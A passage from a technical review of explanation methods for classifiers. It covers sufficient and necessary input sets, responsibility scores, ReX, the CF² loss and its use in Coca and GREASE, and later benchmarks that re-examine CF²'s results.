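*Answer-Set Programs for Reasoning about Counterfactual Interventions and Responsibility Scores for Classification* (Bertossi and Reyes, 2021) applies the simpler score $1/(1+k)$ to a classifier that decides whether the weather suits tennis. On a rainy, hot day with normal humidity and weak wind, the classifier outputs yes. Changing the humidity to high reverses the decision, so humidity has responsibility 1. With the paper's probabilities, changing only the outlook to sunny or only the wind to strong leaves the output at yes, but making both changes reverses it, so each has responsibility 1/2. Temperature has responsibility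 0, because heat already counts against playing and any change would make a yes more likely.

### Inputs that influence one another

All these scores assume that an analyst can change one input while the others stay fixed. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, August 2026) does not make this assumption. Its method takes a trained network and a causal model of how the network's inputs, all yes-or-no variables, affect one another. When the method changes one input, the change spreads to the inputs that depend on it, except those the method holds at their actual values as a contingency.

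In their example, a network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, and the bank counts 0.5 or more as high risk. The applicant has a high income, high expenses and a negative cashflow. Changing "high expenses" to "no" lowers the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. Ending the negative cashflow alone leaves the risk high, because under the example's background conditions it also gives the applicant unsecured debt. Holding unsecured debt at its actual value of "no" as well brings the score below 0.5, so the negative cashflow is also a cause, with unsecured debt as its contingency.

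The program considers possible causes from smallest to largest and skips any that contain a cause already found. For each candidate, every other variable can either respond naturally or stay at its actual value. The program uses bound propagation to calculate a range of scores for a whole group of these combinations at once. If every score in the range gives the original decision, it discards the group. If every score gives a different decision, it has found a cause. Otherwise it splits the group and repeats the calculation. For "high income", the first range runs from 0.08 to 1.00, which includes scores on both sides of 0.5, so the program splits the group. After two rounds of splitting, all four ranges lie above 0.5, so high income alone is not a cause.

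The new program finds every minimal cause, but only for small problems. With 28 variables, each of which can belong to the cause, belong to the contingency or respond naturally, there are about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$ possibilities. The program finished every run of that size within the 180-second limit, with a median time of 34.5 seconds. Brute force already failed at 22 variables, and the new program failed on every run with 34 or more. Network size mattered much less than the number of variables. Of the 115 runs on artificial problems that the program completed, 68.7 percent had more than one minimal cause, so a method that returned only one would usually have missed others.

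Strobel and colleagues also studied a network that flags households receiving US food assistance for a check of their benefits. When they treated the inputs as independent, the median number of causes rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9 percent of the causes they found were spurious according to their causal model. They built this model from the programme's regulations and assumed it was correct, so the 14.9 percent figure depends on that assumption. The extra causes are wrong about what could happen to a household, but they may still describe how the network behaves.

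### Finding both kinds of set in a photograph

Photographs have far too many pixels for an exact search. Chockler and colleagues built ReX, the program behind the earlier comparison of 15 ImageNet classifiers, to approximate one. It treats the classifier as a black box and works as follows:

1. Cut the photograph at random into four rectangles. Run the classifier with different combinations of them covered, and calculate each rectangle's sufficient responsibility.
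2. Take the smallest combination that preserves the decision. Cut each of its rectangles into four and score the new pieces in the same way, keeping the rest of the combination visible.
3. Stop when a piece has fewer than ten pixels or all four pieces score the same.
4. Repeat the whole process from 20 random starting cuts, and average the scores of each pixel.
5. Starting from a blank image, restore the pixels from the highest score down until the original decision returns.

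The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of pixels, instead of doubling with each added pixel. The final set always passes the factual test, but it may contain unnecessary pixels. In the four-input rule, for example, all four working inputs have a sufficient responsibility of 1/2, so a search by score might restore a, then c, then b, and return three inputs when two would be enough.

For a ResNet-50 network and photographs from ImageNet, ReX's sets covered 3.3 percent of the image on average. The researchers also applied the last step to rankings from other methods, and the resulting sets covered 6.5 percent for LIME and 4.9 percent for Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal layers. On a vision transformer, ReX's sets covered 16.9 percent and LIME's covered 22.5 percent. ReX took about six seconds per photograph. Its smaller sets are evidence that its ranking suits the factual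 test, the test it was designed for.

A ranking that does well on the factual test can score poorly on the counterfactual one. One photograph of a starfish contained four separate regions that were each sufficient for the network's classification. Restoring pixels in ReX's order quickly brought back the network's confidence, but deleting them in the same order lowered it slowly, because the network could still use the regions that remained. Its confidence during the deletion averaged 32 percent of the original level, compared with 10 percent for a bison photograph with only one such region. Chockler and colleagues argue that a slow fall, which researchers often take as a sign of a poor ranking, can instead mean that the picture contains several explanations.

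Kelly and Chockler extended ReX to look for sets that pass both tests. They call a decisive set, one that is both sufficient and necessary, a complete explanation if no smaller part of it is also decisive. Their program moves pixels one by one, in order of responsibility, from the original photograph to a blank image. It stops when the new image gets the original class and what remains of the photograph does not. In the four-input rule, any order of moving a, b, c and d reaches a decisive set at the third input. For larger rules and photographs, the result is again only approximately minimal.

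The class that the classifier assigns after an explanation is removed from a photograph shows what the removed pixels distinguish. In a picture of a colobus monkey, the complete explanation lay mostly around the muzzle. When the program removed it, ResNet-50 chose "guenon", another monkey. The removed pixels distinguished one kind of monkey from another, and the rest of the picture was enough to identify a monkey. Similarly, removing the explanation from the ladybug picture gave "leaf beetle", another beetle.

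The researchers can also require a complete explanation to reach a chosen share of the original confidence, because a sufficient set can preserve the class with almost no confidence. For a picture of a washbasin, the sufficient set had a confidence of only 0.04, while the complete explanation had 0.757, more than the 0.60 of the whole photograph. Some of the other pixels must therefore have counted against the decision. ReX needed about 53 percent of the image on average to match the original confidence exactly, compared with about 4 percent for sufficient sets. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) uses sufficient and complete sets as material for altering medical images.

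### Reproducing a crash and preventing one

The difference between the tests matters in practice when an engineer investigates a failure. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues studied simulated cars that a neural network steers around obstacles in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (October 2026). The inputs are the obstacles, and the outcome to explain is a crash into a particular one. An engineer can delete an obstacle from the simulation, so they don't have to choose a replacement value for it.

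In one crash, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were a minimal sufficient set, and so were 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 did not prevent the crash, because the second set remained. Removing 1 and 3 together did prevent it, although those two obstacles alone would not have caused it. Removing obstacle 6 would also have avoided that crash, because it was the one the car hit, but this is of little use to an engineer. If these were the only two sufficient sets and extra obstacles could never prevent the crash, the duality would make obstacle 5 a necessary set by itself. The second condition is doubtful, because an extra obstacle may make the car take a different path.

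Yaacov and colleagues use each kind of set for a different purpose. To reproduce a failure, an engineer keeps a sufficient set fixed and varies everything else, which can produce many similar crashes for debugging. Each new scene still needs its own simulation, because the factual test only showed that the set causes the crash on an otherwise empty track. To avoid the failure, the engineer changes the members of a necessary set.

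To find necessary sets, their program removes 50 random groups of obstacles and keeps the smallest groups that change the outcome. It uses these groups to estimate each obstacle's responsibility, removes obstacles in that order until the outcome changes, and then drops from the resulting set any obstacles not needed for the change. In tests on two driving simulators, with 15 to 19 obstacles per scene, the program needed fewer simulations than an exhaustive search in every setting, but the size of the reduction varied widely. The average number of simulations fell from 301 to 76 in one setting with 18 obstacles, but only from 340 to 324 in another with 19.

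They then moved the obstacles in the necessary sets slightly to find a similar scene without the original crash. With 400 simulations per scene, this always worked in the simpler simulator. In the harder one it worked in most cases, and more often than either random changes or DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from past successes and failures. The new scenes were also closer to the original in nearly every setting. But the researchers did not try moving the obstacles in sufficient sets, so the experiment does not measure how much choosing necessary sets over sufficient ones contributed. Success also only meant avoiding the original crash, so a car that missed obstacle 6 but hit obstacle 4 would count as a success.

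### How hard the searches are

With a fixed replacement value, testing a given set is easy, but showing that it is minimal can be much harder. Chockler and colleagues proved that checking whether a set is a minimal sufficient set is co-NP-complete, and Kelly and Chockler proved the same for minimal necessary sets and complete explanations. A smaller set that passes is a short proof that a set is not minimal, but some minimal sets probably have no short proof that they are minimal. The difficulty arises when adding inputs to a set can overturn the classifier's decision. A set may then fail when any single member is removed, even though a smaller part of it passes. Without such reversals, it is enough to try removing each member once.

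Finding the smallest set is harder still if the set has to guarantee the decision whatever values the other inputs take. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, this problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard for general neural networks, which most computer scientists believe makes it harder than any problem in NP. To confirm even one proposed set, a program has to establish that no combination of values for the other inputs changes the decision. Contrastive explanations are easier to confirm, because running the classifier once on the altered case shows whether the decision changes.

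Finding the smallest change is still hard for most single models and for combinations of models, as Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) report in their survey of known results, *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. Fast methods do exist for decision trees and for monotonic classifiers, in which raising an input can never lower the predicted class. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney also prove that in several settings, probably no fast method can guarantee even a change close to the smallest.

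Dependencies between the inputs make it harder to identify causes. Chockler and colleagues cite Halpern's proof that, in general causal models, deciding whether a single variable is an actual cause is NP-complete. When the inputs do not influence one another, as in their model of an image, one run is enough to decide this. Bertossi notes that responsibility is hard to compute even for classifiers with only yes-or-no inputs, because a program may have to search through a huge number of contingencies to find the smallest one.

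## Scoring inputs by both tests at once

An exact search for a decisive set takes too long for most photographs and graphs. Dual-view scoring is a faster method that combines the results of both tests into one number, called a loss, and uses gradient descent to adjust a mask until the loss is low. It does not guarantee a decisive set, but it can handle thousands of inputs at once.

### One region for both tests

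Dabkowski and Gal (2017) applied this idea to photographs in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*. To show why one test is not enough, they used Fong and Vedaldi's mask search on a picture of seals. The smallest sufficient region was tiny and held parts of one seal's face, including the whiskers. A person would struggle to recognise the animal from it, but the classifier was over 90 percent confident. The smallest necessary region was much larger because it had to cover all the evidence of seals.

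They wanted a single region that did well on both tests, so they looked for a mask $M$ that minimises

$$\lambda_1\, TV(M) + \lambda_2\, AV(M) - \log p_c\big(\Phi(v; M)\big) + \lambda_3\, p_c\big(\Phi(v; 1 - M)\big)^{\lambda_4}$$

Here $\Phi(v; M)$ is the photograph with everything outside the region replaced, and $p_c$ is the probability of the chosen class. The first term penalises sharp differences between neighbouring mask values, and the second penalises large regions. The third, the factual test, is low when the chosen class gets a high probability from the region alone. The last, the counterfactual test, reverses the mask, so it is low when the class gets a low probability from the rest of the photograph.

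With ImageNet photographs, the researchers set $\lambda_3$ to 5 and the exponent $\lambda_4$ to 0.3. The small exponent makes the search continue even when the probability is already low. Reducing the probability from 1 percent to 0.1 percent lowers the last term of the loss from about 1.26 to 0.63. Without the exponent, the same change would lower it by only 0.045.

Replacing pixels can also add evidence. A green patch might suggest grass, for example, which could raise the probability of "giraffe". To stop the masks from exploiting one kind of replacement, Dabkowski and Gal varied it at random. They used a blurred copy of the photograph half the time and a random colour with added noise the other half.

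They also trained a second network to draw the masks, so nobody has to run a new search for each photograph. After training on 250,000 photographs, it could produce more than 100 masks per second. At first this network always marked the main object, whatever class it was given. The researchers fixed this by giving it a wrong class 30 percent of the time and penalising any region it marked in those cases.

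They evaluated regions with the same kind of cropping test as Chang and colleagues. The score is $\log \max(a, 0.05) - \log p$, where $a$ is the crop's share of the photograph and $p$ is the probability of the class on the crop, and lower is better. For the classifier GoogLeNet, their regions scored 0.318. The better of two earlier methods scored 0.415, and boxes people drew around the objects scored 0.284.

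This score resembles the factual test, so it does not show whether removing the regions would change the decision. The experiments also did not include a version trained with only one of the two tests, so some of the improvement may have come from the mask-drawing network rather than the combined loss.

### The CF² loss

Tan and colleagues developed a similar method for graphs and called it CF², for "counterfactual and factual". It has a mask $F$ over the table of node attributes $X$ as well as the mask $M$ over the table of links $A$. The factual test uses the kept part, $(A \odot M,\ X \odot F)$, and the counterfactual test uses the rest, $(A - A \odot M,\ X - X \odot F)$.

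Let $c$ be the original class, and let $s$ be the runner-up, meaning whichever other class has the highest probability on the altered graph. CF² defines the strength of an explanation on each test as

$$S_f = P(c \mid \text{kept}) \qquad\qquad S_c = -P(c \mid \text{rest})$$

The minus sign makes a higher number better in both cases. The aim is to find the smallest explanation that is strong enough on both:

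$$\min_{M, F}\; \|M\|_0 + \|F\|_0 \quad \text{such that} \quad S_f > P(s \mid \text{kept}) \ \text{ and } \ S_c > -P(s \mid \text{rest})$$

The first part counts the ones in the two masks. The conditions require $c$ to be more probable than every other class on the kept inputs and less probable than at least one other class on the rest. Comparing $c$ with the most probable other class works better than using a fixed cut-off, because a probability of 0.40 can be the highest of six but never the highest of two.

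Gradient descent cannot work with counts or yes-or-no conditions, so Tan and colleagues relax the problem. They let the masks take intermediate values and add these up instead of counting ones. They also replace each condition with a loss:

$$L_f = \max\big(0,\ \gamma + P(s \mid \text{kept}) - P(c \mid \text{kept})\big)$$

$$L_c = \max\big(0,\ \gamma + P(c \mid \text{rest}) - P(s \mid \text{rest})\big)$$

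The margin $\gamma$ is 0.5, so a loss reaches zero only when the right class leads by at least 0.5. The full problem is then

$$\min_{M, F}\; \|M\|_1 + \|F\|_1 + \lambda\big(\alpha L_f + (1 - \alpha) L_c\big)$$

A higher $\lambda$ gives more weight to passing the tests and less to keeping the explanation small. A higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to the factual test and less to the counterfactual one. When the search ends, the program keeps the links and attributes with mask values above 0.5.

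### Working out the loss

Suppose a graph classifier has two classes. The kept links alone give the original class a probability of 0.90 and the other class 0.10. After their removal, the rest of the graph still gives the original class 0.60 and the other class 0.40. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the losses are

$$L_f = \max(0,\ 0.5 + 0.10 - 0.90) = 0$$

$$L_c = \max(0,\ 0.5 + 0.60 - 0.40) = 0.7$$

$$0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28$$

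This set easily passes the factual test but fails the counterfactual test. To lower the loss, the program has to add or exchange links so that the rest of the graph supports the original class less. If another link lowers the rest's score for the original class to 0.40, against 0.60 for the other class, $L_c$ falls to 0.3 and the weighted loss to 0.12. The set now passes both tests, but the loss reaches zero only when the rest gives the original class 0.25 and the other class 0.75.

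The objective also penalizes each addition, so raising the total of the mask values by 1 is worthwhile only if it lowers the weighted loss by more than $1/\lambda$. Tan and colleagues used values of $\lambda$ from 20 to 1,000 for different datasets, so this threshold ranged from 0.05 to 0.001.

The rule "(a and b) or (c and d)" shows what the combined loss adds. Suppose the classifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when the rule holds and 0.1 when it does not, and all the inputs are present. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\lambda = 10$, the totals are:

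| Set kept | Size | $L_f$ | $L_c$ | Weighted loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.30 | 13.0 |
| a, b | 2 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.52 | 7.2 |
| a, c | 2 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.78 | 9.8 |
| a, b, c | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| a, b, c, d | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |

The decisive set {a, b, c} has the lowest total, tied with the other three decisive sets. If $\alpha$ is 1, only the factual test counts, and {a, b} has the lowest total, 2. If $\alpha$ is 0, {a, c} has the lowest total instead. Any value of $\alpha$ between about 0.08 and 0.92 gives a decisive set. But if $\lambda$ is below about 2.3, keeping no inputs gives the lowest total.

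### Results on molecules and planted shapes

Tan and colleagues compared CF² with three other methods. GNNExplainer searches with the factual test, and CF-GNNExplainer searches with the counterfactual test. Gem uses the effects of removing links to train a network that chooses links.

One of their datasets, Mutag0, contains 2,301 molecules that a classifier sorts by whether they cause mutations. The researchers made it from a larger collection by keeping only mutagens that contain nitrobenzene (a ring of carbon atoms with a nitro group attached) and non-mutagens that don't. A molecule in Mutag0 is therefore a mutagen exactly when it contains nitrobenzene, and the researchers treated nitrobenzene as the correct explanation. The classifier was 98 percent accurate.

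Tan and colleagues combined PS and PN, their success rates on the factual and counterfactual tests, with a harmonic mean:

$$F_{NS} = \frac{2 \cdot PN \cdot PS}{PN + PS}$$

The harmonic mean is low if either rate is low. On Mutag0, for example, CF-GNNExplainer's rates have an ordinary average of 51.9 but a harmonic mean ($F_{NS}$) of only 13.9.

| Method | Links kept | PN (%) | PS (%) | $F_{NS}$ (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
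|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 15.00 | 71.79 | 97.44 | 82.67 | 59.71 | 85.17 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 7.72 | 96.26 | 7.48 | 13.88 | 66.09 | 39.46 |
| Gem | 15.00 | 83.01 | 76.42 | 79.58 | 63.12 | 47.11 |
| CF² | 14.95 | 97.44 | 100.00 | 98.70 | 65.28 | 88.59 |

Precision is the share of chosen links that belong to the correct explanation, and recall is the share of the correct explanation that the method found. CF-GNNExplainer's sets were precise but covered less than half of the nitrobenzene group. Removing these sets nearly always changed the decision, but keeping only them hardly ever preserved it. GNNExplainer found most of the group but also included more irrelevant links. CF² had almost the same precision as CF-GNNExplainer and higher recall than GNNExplainer. It chose about as many links as GNNExplainer, so set size does not explain its advantage over that method. CF-GNNExplainer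 chose only half as many, which probably explains some of its low PS.

The results were similar on graphs with planted shapes. For nodes in planted "houses", CF² had the highest precision (73 percent) and recall (68 percent). On trees with planted rings, its recall was 74 percent, compared with 68 percent for GNNExplainer and 47 percent for CF-GNNExplainer. Its precision was 85 percent, slightly below CF-GNNExplainer's 87 percent. GNNExplainer and Gem had an advantage on these graphs because the researchers told them the size of the planted shape, which CF² had to determine itself.

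Most of the experiments used an $\alpha$ of 0.6. When Tan and colleagues varied $\alpha$ on Mutag0 and the graph with houses, every value they tried between 0 and 1 gave better explanations than 0 or 1 did, and the exact value made little difference. Judging from the four-input rule, this may be because they set $\lambda$ to 1,000 and 500 on these datasets. With $\lambda$ that high, failing either test is penalized far more than adding a few links, unless $\alpha$ is almost exactly 0 or 1.

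### How much the scores prove

CF² had the highest $F_{NS}$ on all six tasks. This is weak evidence that its explanations are better, because its loss is a smoothed version of the two tests that $F_{NS}$ combines, while the other methods optimize different objectives. Precision and recall are more independent of CF²'s loss, although they assume that the classifier relies on the planted shape or the nitrobenzene group.

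$F_{NS}$ can also be high when most sets are not decisive, because it combines two separate rates. On the graph with houses, 77 percent of CF²'s sets passed the counterfactual test and 68 percent passed the factual test, so the share that passed both could be anywhere from 45 to 68 percent. On NCI1, a dataset of compounds tested against lung cancer cells, every set passed the counterfactual test but more than a third failed the factual one. On Mutag0, at least 97 percent of the sets must have been decisive.

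One of the reported scores is wrong. In a task based on CiteSeer, a network of scientific papers, the methods had to choose attributes of the papers instead of links. GNNExplainer had a PN of 71.64 and a PS of 99.50, which give an $F_{NS}$ of 83.3, not the reported 72.79. The corrected score is almost level with CF²'s 83.6, so CF² no longer has a clear lead on this task. Tan and colleagues report that CF² improved on the best competing score by an average of 13.57 percent across the six tasks. With the correction, that average falls only slightly, to about 13.1 percent.

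The researchers also tested whether $F_{NS}$ could replace a comparison with correct explanations, which most real datasets lack. On the three datasets with known explanations, they ranked the four methods by $F_{NS}$ and by $F_1$, which combines precision and recall. The two rankings were identical on all three. When they used accuracy instead of $F_1$, the agreement with $F_{NS}$ was weaker on two of the datasets.

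Two random rankings of four methods have a 1 in 24 chance of matching exactly, so three exact matches are unlikely to be luck. But the study used the same four methods each time, and CF² was designed to do well on both tests. The result also concerns averages over whole datasets, so it does not show that an individual explanation is more likely to be correct if it passes both tests.

### Explaining flaws in code

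Cao, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Coca*, used the CF² loss to explain why graph neural networks flag code as vulnerable, and called the approach "dual-view causal inference". A programmer who receives a warning wants to see all the statements involved in the flaw without reading through many harmless ones. The researchers expected the factual test to help include the involved statements and the counterfactual test to help exclude the harmless ones.

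They also thought that a better search would not be enough by itself. Simple edits, such as renaming a variable, can change a detector's decision even though the program does the same thing as before. An explanation of such a detector may reflect these accidents instead of the flaw. Coca therefore has two stages, the first of which trains a more stable detector:

1. Rewrite each program without changing what it does. Coca has six kinds of edit, including renaming variables, turning "for" loops into "while" loops and swapping the two branches of an "if" statement while reversing its condition.
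2. Train the part of the detector that turns a program into a list of numbers. The training gives similar numbers to a program and its rewritten version, and to programs with the same label, while pushing other programs apart.
3. Freeze that part and train a classifier on the numbers it produces.

The second stage explains the new detector's warnings using the CF² loss with $\alpha$ set to 0.5, then translates the chosen part of the graph back into statements. The formula in the paper has no $\lambda$. If the mask values are simply added up, this formula cannot be exactly what the program minimises, because the weighted loss is never more than 1.5. Any mask with a larger total would be worse than an empty one, so an explanation could hardly contain more than two links or attributes. The program presumably scales the terms in some other way.

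Cao and colleagues applied Coca to three detectors, Devign, ReVeal and DeepWuKong. They evaluated the explanations on 10,000 vulnerable pieces of code from D2A, a dataset that marks the statements involved in each flaw. To isolate the effect of using both tests, they also replaced Coca's explainer with methods that use only one. These are the results for ReVeal after the more robust training:

| Method | Test used | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Overlap (%) |
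|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | factual | 23.06 | 47.28 | 17.11 |
| PGExplainer | factual | 26.84 | 51.34 | 21.39 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | counterfactual | 39.11 | 34.72 | 28.66 |
| Coca | both | 49.52 | 58.39 | 44.97 |

Overlap is the number of statements that appear in both the explanation and the marked flaw, divided by the number that appear in either. As on the molecules, the factual methods found more of the correct explanation and the counterfactual method was more precise. Coca beat them all on both measures. It also came first on the other two detectors, but some of its leads were small. On DeepWuKong, for example, its recall was 47.6 percent, compared with 46.8 percent for PGExplainer.

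One function in the encryption library OpenSSL had a flaw that could make it write past the end of a block of memory, and three of its statements were involved. Coca returned five statements, including all three. The three competing programs each found one or two of them, and at least 71 percent of the statements they returned were irrelevant.

### The effect of the robust training

The more robust training improved explanations even from other methods. IVDetect, which uses GNNExplainer, and P2IM, which shrinks a program to a small piece that the detector still flags, both gained from it:

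| Explanation method | Overlap with ordinary training (%) | Overlap with robust training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IVDetect, on its own detector | 17.06 | 25.19 |
| P2IM, on ReVeal | 28.94 | 36.29 |
| Coca's explainer, on ReVeal | 34.36 | 44.97 |

P2IM with the robust version of ReVeal did slightly better than Coca's explainer with the ordinary version, so for this detector, improving the training helped more than switching explainers. As with other kinds of retraining, however, the new explanations describe the retrained classifier, not the original.

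The training also made the detectors somewhat better at finding flaws. ReVeal's precision rose from 31 to 36 percent and its recall from 38 to 41 percent. Nearly two thirds of ReVeal's warnings were still false, so it must often rely on something other than a real flaw. This limits what the comparison with marked statements can show about the detector's reasons. Cao and colleagues did not report how often Coca's explanations passed either test.

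Three master's students and two security experts also judged Coca's explanations for 50 vulnerable functions, ten per person. They agreed at least somewhat that the explanation contained enough information in 86 percent of cases and that it was concise enough in 94 percent. But they saw no explanations from other methods, so the study cannot show that using both tests helped. They also saw a description of each flaw and the marked statements next to the explanation, so they did not have to understand the flaw from Coca's output alone. The explanations came from DeepWuKong, which the paper calls the best-performing detector, although it ranked last of the three in the paper's measurements of overlap.

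Chu and colleagues' CFExplainer, which uses only the counterfactual test, usually outperformed factual methods on similar detectors. Neither team compared its program with the other's, and they used different code and standards for a correct explanation, so it is unclear whether adding the factual test would improve CFExplainer.

### Explaining recommendations

*GREASE* (2022) also applies both tests, but to recommender systems, which predict the products or films a person will want. The inputs are the person's past interactions, such as purchases. The factual test checks whether an item stays among the top recommendations when only certain interactions are kept, and the counterfactual test checks whether it drops off the list when those interactions are removed.

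The survey *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023) calls GREASE a natural extension of CF², but notes that GREASE learns a separate mask for each test. GREASE can therefore return one sufficient set and one necessary set, neither of which has to pass both tests. It also learns its masks on a substitute model trained to imitate the recommender, so its explanations depend on how good the imitation is.

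*A Reinforcement Learning Method to Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Session-based Recommendation* (2025) extends the idea to systems that base recommendations on a short sequence of recent actions. Like Tan and colleagues, it uses both tests because sufficient sets may contain redundant items and necessary sets may leave out important ones.

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *From Top-1 to Top-K*, re-tested eleven explanation methods, including CF² and GREASE, on three datasets and six recommender models. They found that the trade-off between changing the recommendations and keeping the explanation small depended strongly on the method and the setting. Several graph-based methods also had trouble with large recommender graphs. For methods that return a set of interactions, the study measured only whether changing those interactions removed items from the recommendation list,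 not whether the set was sufficient.

### Whether the advantage held

Later comparisons on graphs have been less favourable to CF². *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) found that CF²'s results varied more between types of graph neural network than those of RCExplainer, another method that removes links to change a decision.

Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, compared CF² directly with CF-GNNExplainer on four tasks that involve classifying nodes. Success here means that the method's changes altered the decision:

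| Graph | CF-GNNExplainer: success rate | CF²: success rate | CF-GNNExplainer: average links changed | CF²: average links changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted houses | 100% | 68.6% | 1.1 | 22.9 |
| Planted rings | 38.7% | 35.2% | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| Cora (scientific papers) | 100% | 4.2% | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 100% | 88.1% | 2.3 | 6.6 |

Aiming to pass both tests can explain why CF² needed more links on three of these graphs, but not why it succeeded less often, since a decisive set also has to pass the counterfactual test. The search may have found poor masks, or the settings may have favored small explanations too strongly, especially on Cora.

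The results also differ greatly from those of Tan and colleagues. On planted houses, their sets averaged 6.2 links, compared with 22.9 here. On planted rings, they reported that removing the chosen links changed the decision in every case, for all four methods. Each study trained its own classifiers, so the success of CF² seems to depend heavily on the classifier and the settings.

CF² also often failed to change the decision when Villia and colleagues applied it to whole graphs. It succeeded for 22 percent of molecules in a dataset on whether substances can enter the brain, and for only 6 percent and 1 percent of graphs in two collections of sentences. A search through combinations of up to two added and two removed links changed the decision for 65, 54 and 44 percent, respectively. Unlike CF², this search could add links, so some of the gap may come from decisions that removal alone cannot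 change.

CF² was better than the other methods at finding the right part of a graph. In a dataset with four kinds of planted shape, 97 percent of the links it removed touched the shape, while no other method exceeded 65 percent. The 97 percent figure is an average over only the 61 percent of graphs for which CF² changed the decision.

*Beyond Edge Deletion* found that CF² and CF-GNNExplainer changed the decision about equally often. Their success rates were identical on 14 of 18 datasets. CF² was ahead on three, by at most three percentage points, and behind on one, a dataset of mutagenic molecules on which CF-GNNExplainer succeeded for 10 percent of the molecules and CF² for none. CF² had succeeded for 97 percent of such molecules in Tan and colleagues' own selection. The many identical rates suggest that the two methods often produced the same altered graphs, perhaps by removing nearly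 all the links.

Neither comparison included the factual test on the sets that CF² found, so the comparisons do not show whether its sets are sufficient more often than those of CF-GNNExplainer, which was the largest difference in the original study. But a set cannot be decisive if removing it does not change the decision, so on several of these datasets CF² rarely found the decisive sets it was designed to find.

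## Other rules for combining sufficiency and necessity

The CF² loss adds up how far a set falls short on each test, using weights the analyst chooses. Other researchers measure the shortfalls differently, or replace the sum with an estimate of the probability that a set passes both tests. These rules mostly give similar ratings to sets that do well on both tests, but can give very different ratings to a set that does well on only one.

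### A weighted sum of two gaps

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* compares scores instead of decisions. Let $f(v)$ be the score of the full case, $f_S(v)$ the average score when only the set $S$ remains, and $f_\emptyset$ the score of the blank case. The paper defines two gaps:

$$\Delta_{suf}(S) = |f(v) - f_S(v)| \qquad\qquad \Delta_{nec}(S) = |f_{\bar S}(v) - f_\emptyset|$$

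The sufficiency gap is small if $S$ alone nearly reproduces the original score. The necessity gap is small if removing $S$ brings the score close to that of the blank case. Among all sets of at most $\tau$ inputs, the aim is to find the one with the lowest weighted sum:

$$\Delta(S) = \alpha\, \Delta_{suf}(S) + (1 - \alpha)\, \Delta_{nec}(S)$$

Unlike CF², this rule does not require the decision to change. The blank brain scan described earlier scores 0.64 for "bleeding", so if removing a region lowered a scan's score to 0.20, the decision would change but the necessity gap would be 0.44.

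Neither gap can be negative, so a weighted sum of $\varepsilon$ limits both of them:

$$\Delta_{suf}(S) \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha} \qquad\qquad \Delta_{nec}(S) \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{1 - \alpha}$$

A low weighted sum doesn't rule out a large gap on a test with a small weight. If the sum is 0.05 and the weights are equal, each gap is at most 0.10. With the same sum and an $\alpha$ of 0.9, the sufficiency gap is at most 0.056, but the necessity gap could be as large as 0.5.

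The paper also proves a theorem about the size of a combined set. Take a set of $\tau_1$ inputs with a sufficiency gap of at most $\varepsilon$ and a set of $\tau_2$ inputs with a necessity gap of at most $\varepsilon$. Assume that adding inputs to either set never pushes its gap above $\varepsilon$, and that $\varepsilon$ is less than half the difference between the full and blank scores. Then some set $S^*$ has a weighted sum of at most $\varepsilon$ and a size in this range:

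$$\max(\tau_1, \tau_2) \leq |S^*| < \tau_1 + \tau_2$$

The proof takes the union of the sufficient set and the necessary set. The union is both sufficient and necessary, because adding inputs to either set preserves its property. It has fewer than $\tau_1 + \tau_2$ members because the two sets must overlap. If they did not, removing the necessary set would leave the sufficient set intact, so the remaining score would be within $\varepsilon$ of both the full score and the blank score, which is impossible because those two scores are too far apart.

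The four-input rule "(a and b) or (c and d)" fits the theorem. The sufficient set {a, b} and the necessary set {a, c} have two members each, and their union {a, b, c} has three, which is at least two and less than four. But the union is not always the smallest decisive set. If "a and c" is also enough for a yes, {a, b} is still sufficient and {b, c} is necessary. Their union again has three members, but {a, c} is now both sufficient and necessary with only two.

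Another theorem links the weighted sum to Shapley values, the averages behind SHAP. Here there are only two "players", the chosen set and all the other inputs. The chosen set's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when the analyst restores it first and when the analyst restores it last, where "adding" means bringing the score closer to the original. The theorem states that

$$\text{Shapley value of } S \;\geq\; |f(v) - f_\emptyset| - \Delta(S)$$

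A set with a low weighted sum therefore has a high guaranteed Shapley value. The paper states this for any $\alpha$, but its proof works only for $\alpha = 1/2$. The four-input rule gives a counterexample for other weights. If a yes scores 1 and a no scores 0, the set {a, c} has a sufficiency gap of 1, a necessity gap of 0 and a Shapley value of 0.5. With equal weights the guaranteed minimum is also 0.5, but with $\alpha = 0.1$ it would be 0.9, which is above the actual value.

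### Brain scans and smiles

The first experiment examined how the weights affect the result. For 100 people in the Californian income data, it found the best set of at most three, six or nine of the ten columns at different values of $\alpha$. With a limit of three columns, the best set changed steadily as $\alpha$ rose. With a limit of six, it changed quickly once the factual test had any weight, then more slowly.

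A tight limit on size can make the weights matter more. In the four-input rule, no set of two inputs passes both tests, so {a, b} is best if $\alpha$ is above 0.5 and {a, c} is best if it is below. With three inputs allowed, {a, b, c} has a sum of zero at every $\alpha$. But a tight limit cannot fully explain the results on the income data, because the best set kept changing even when it could include nine of the ten columns.

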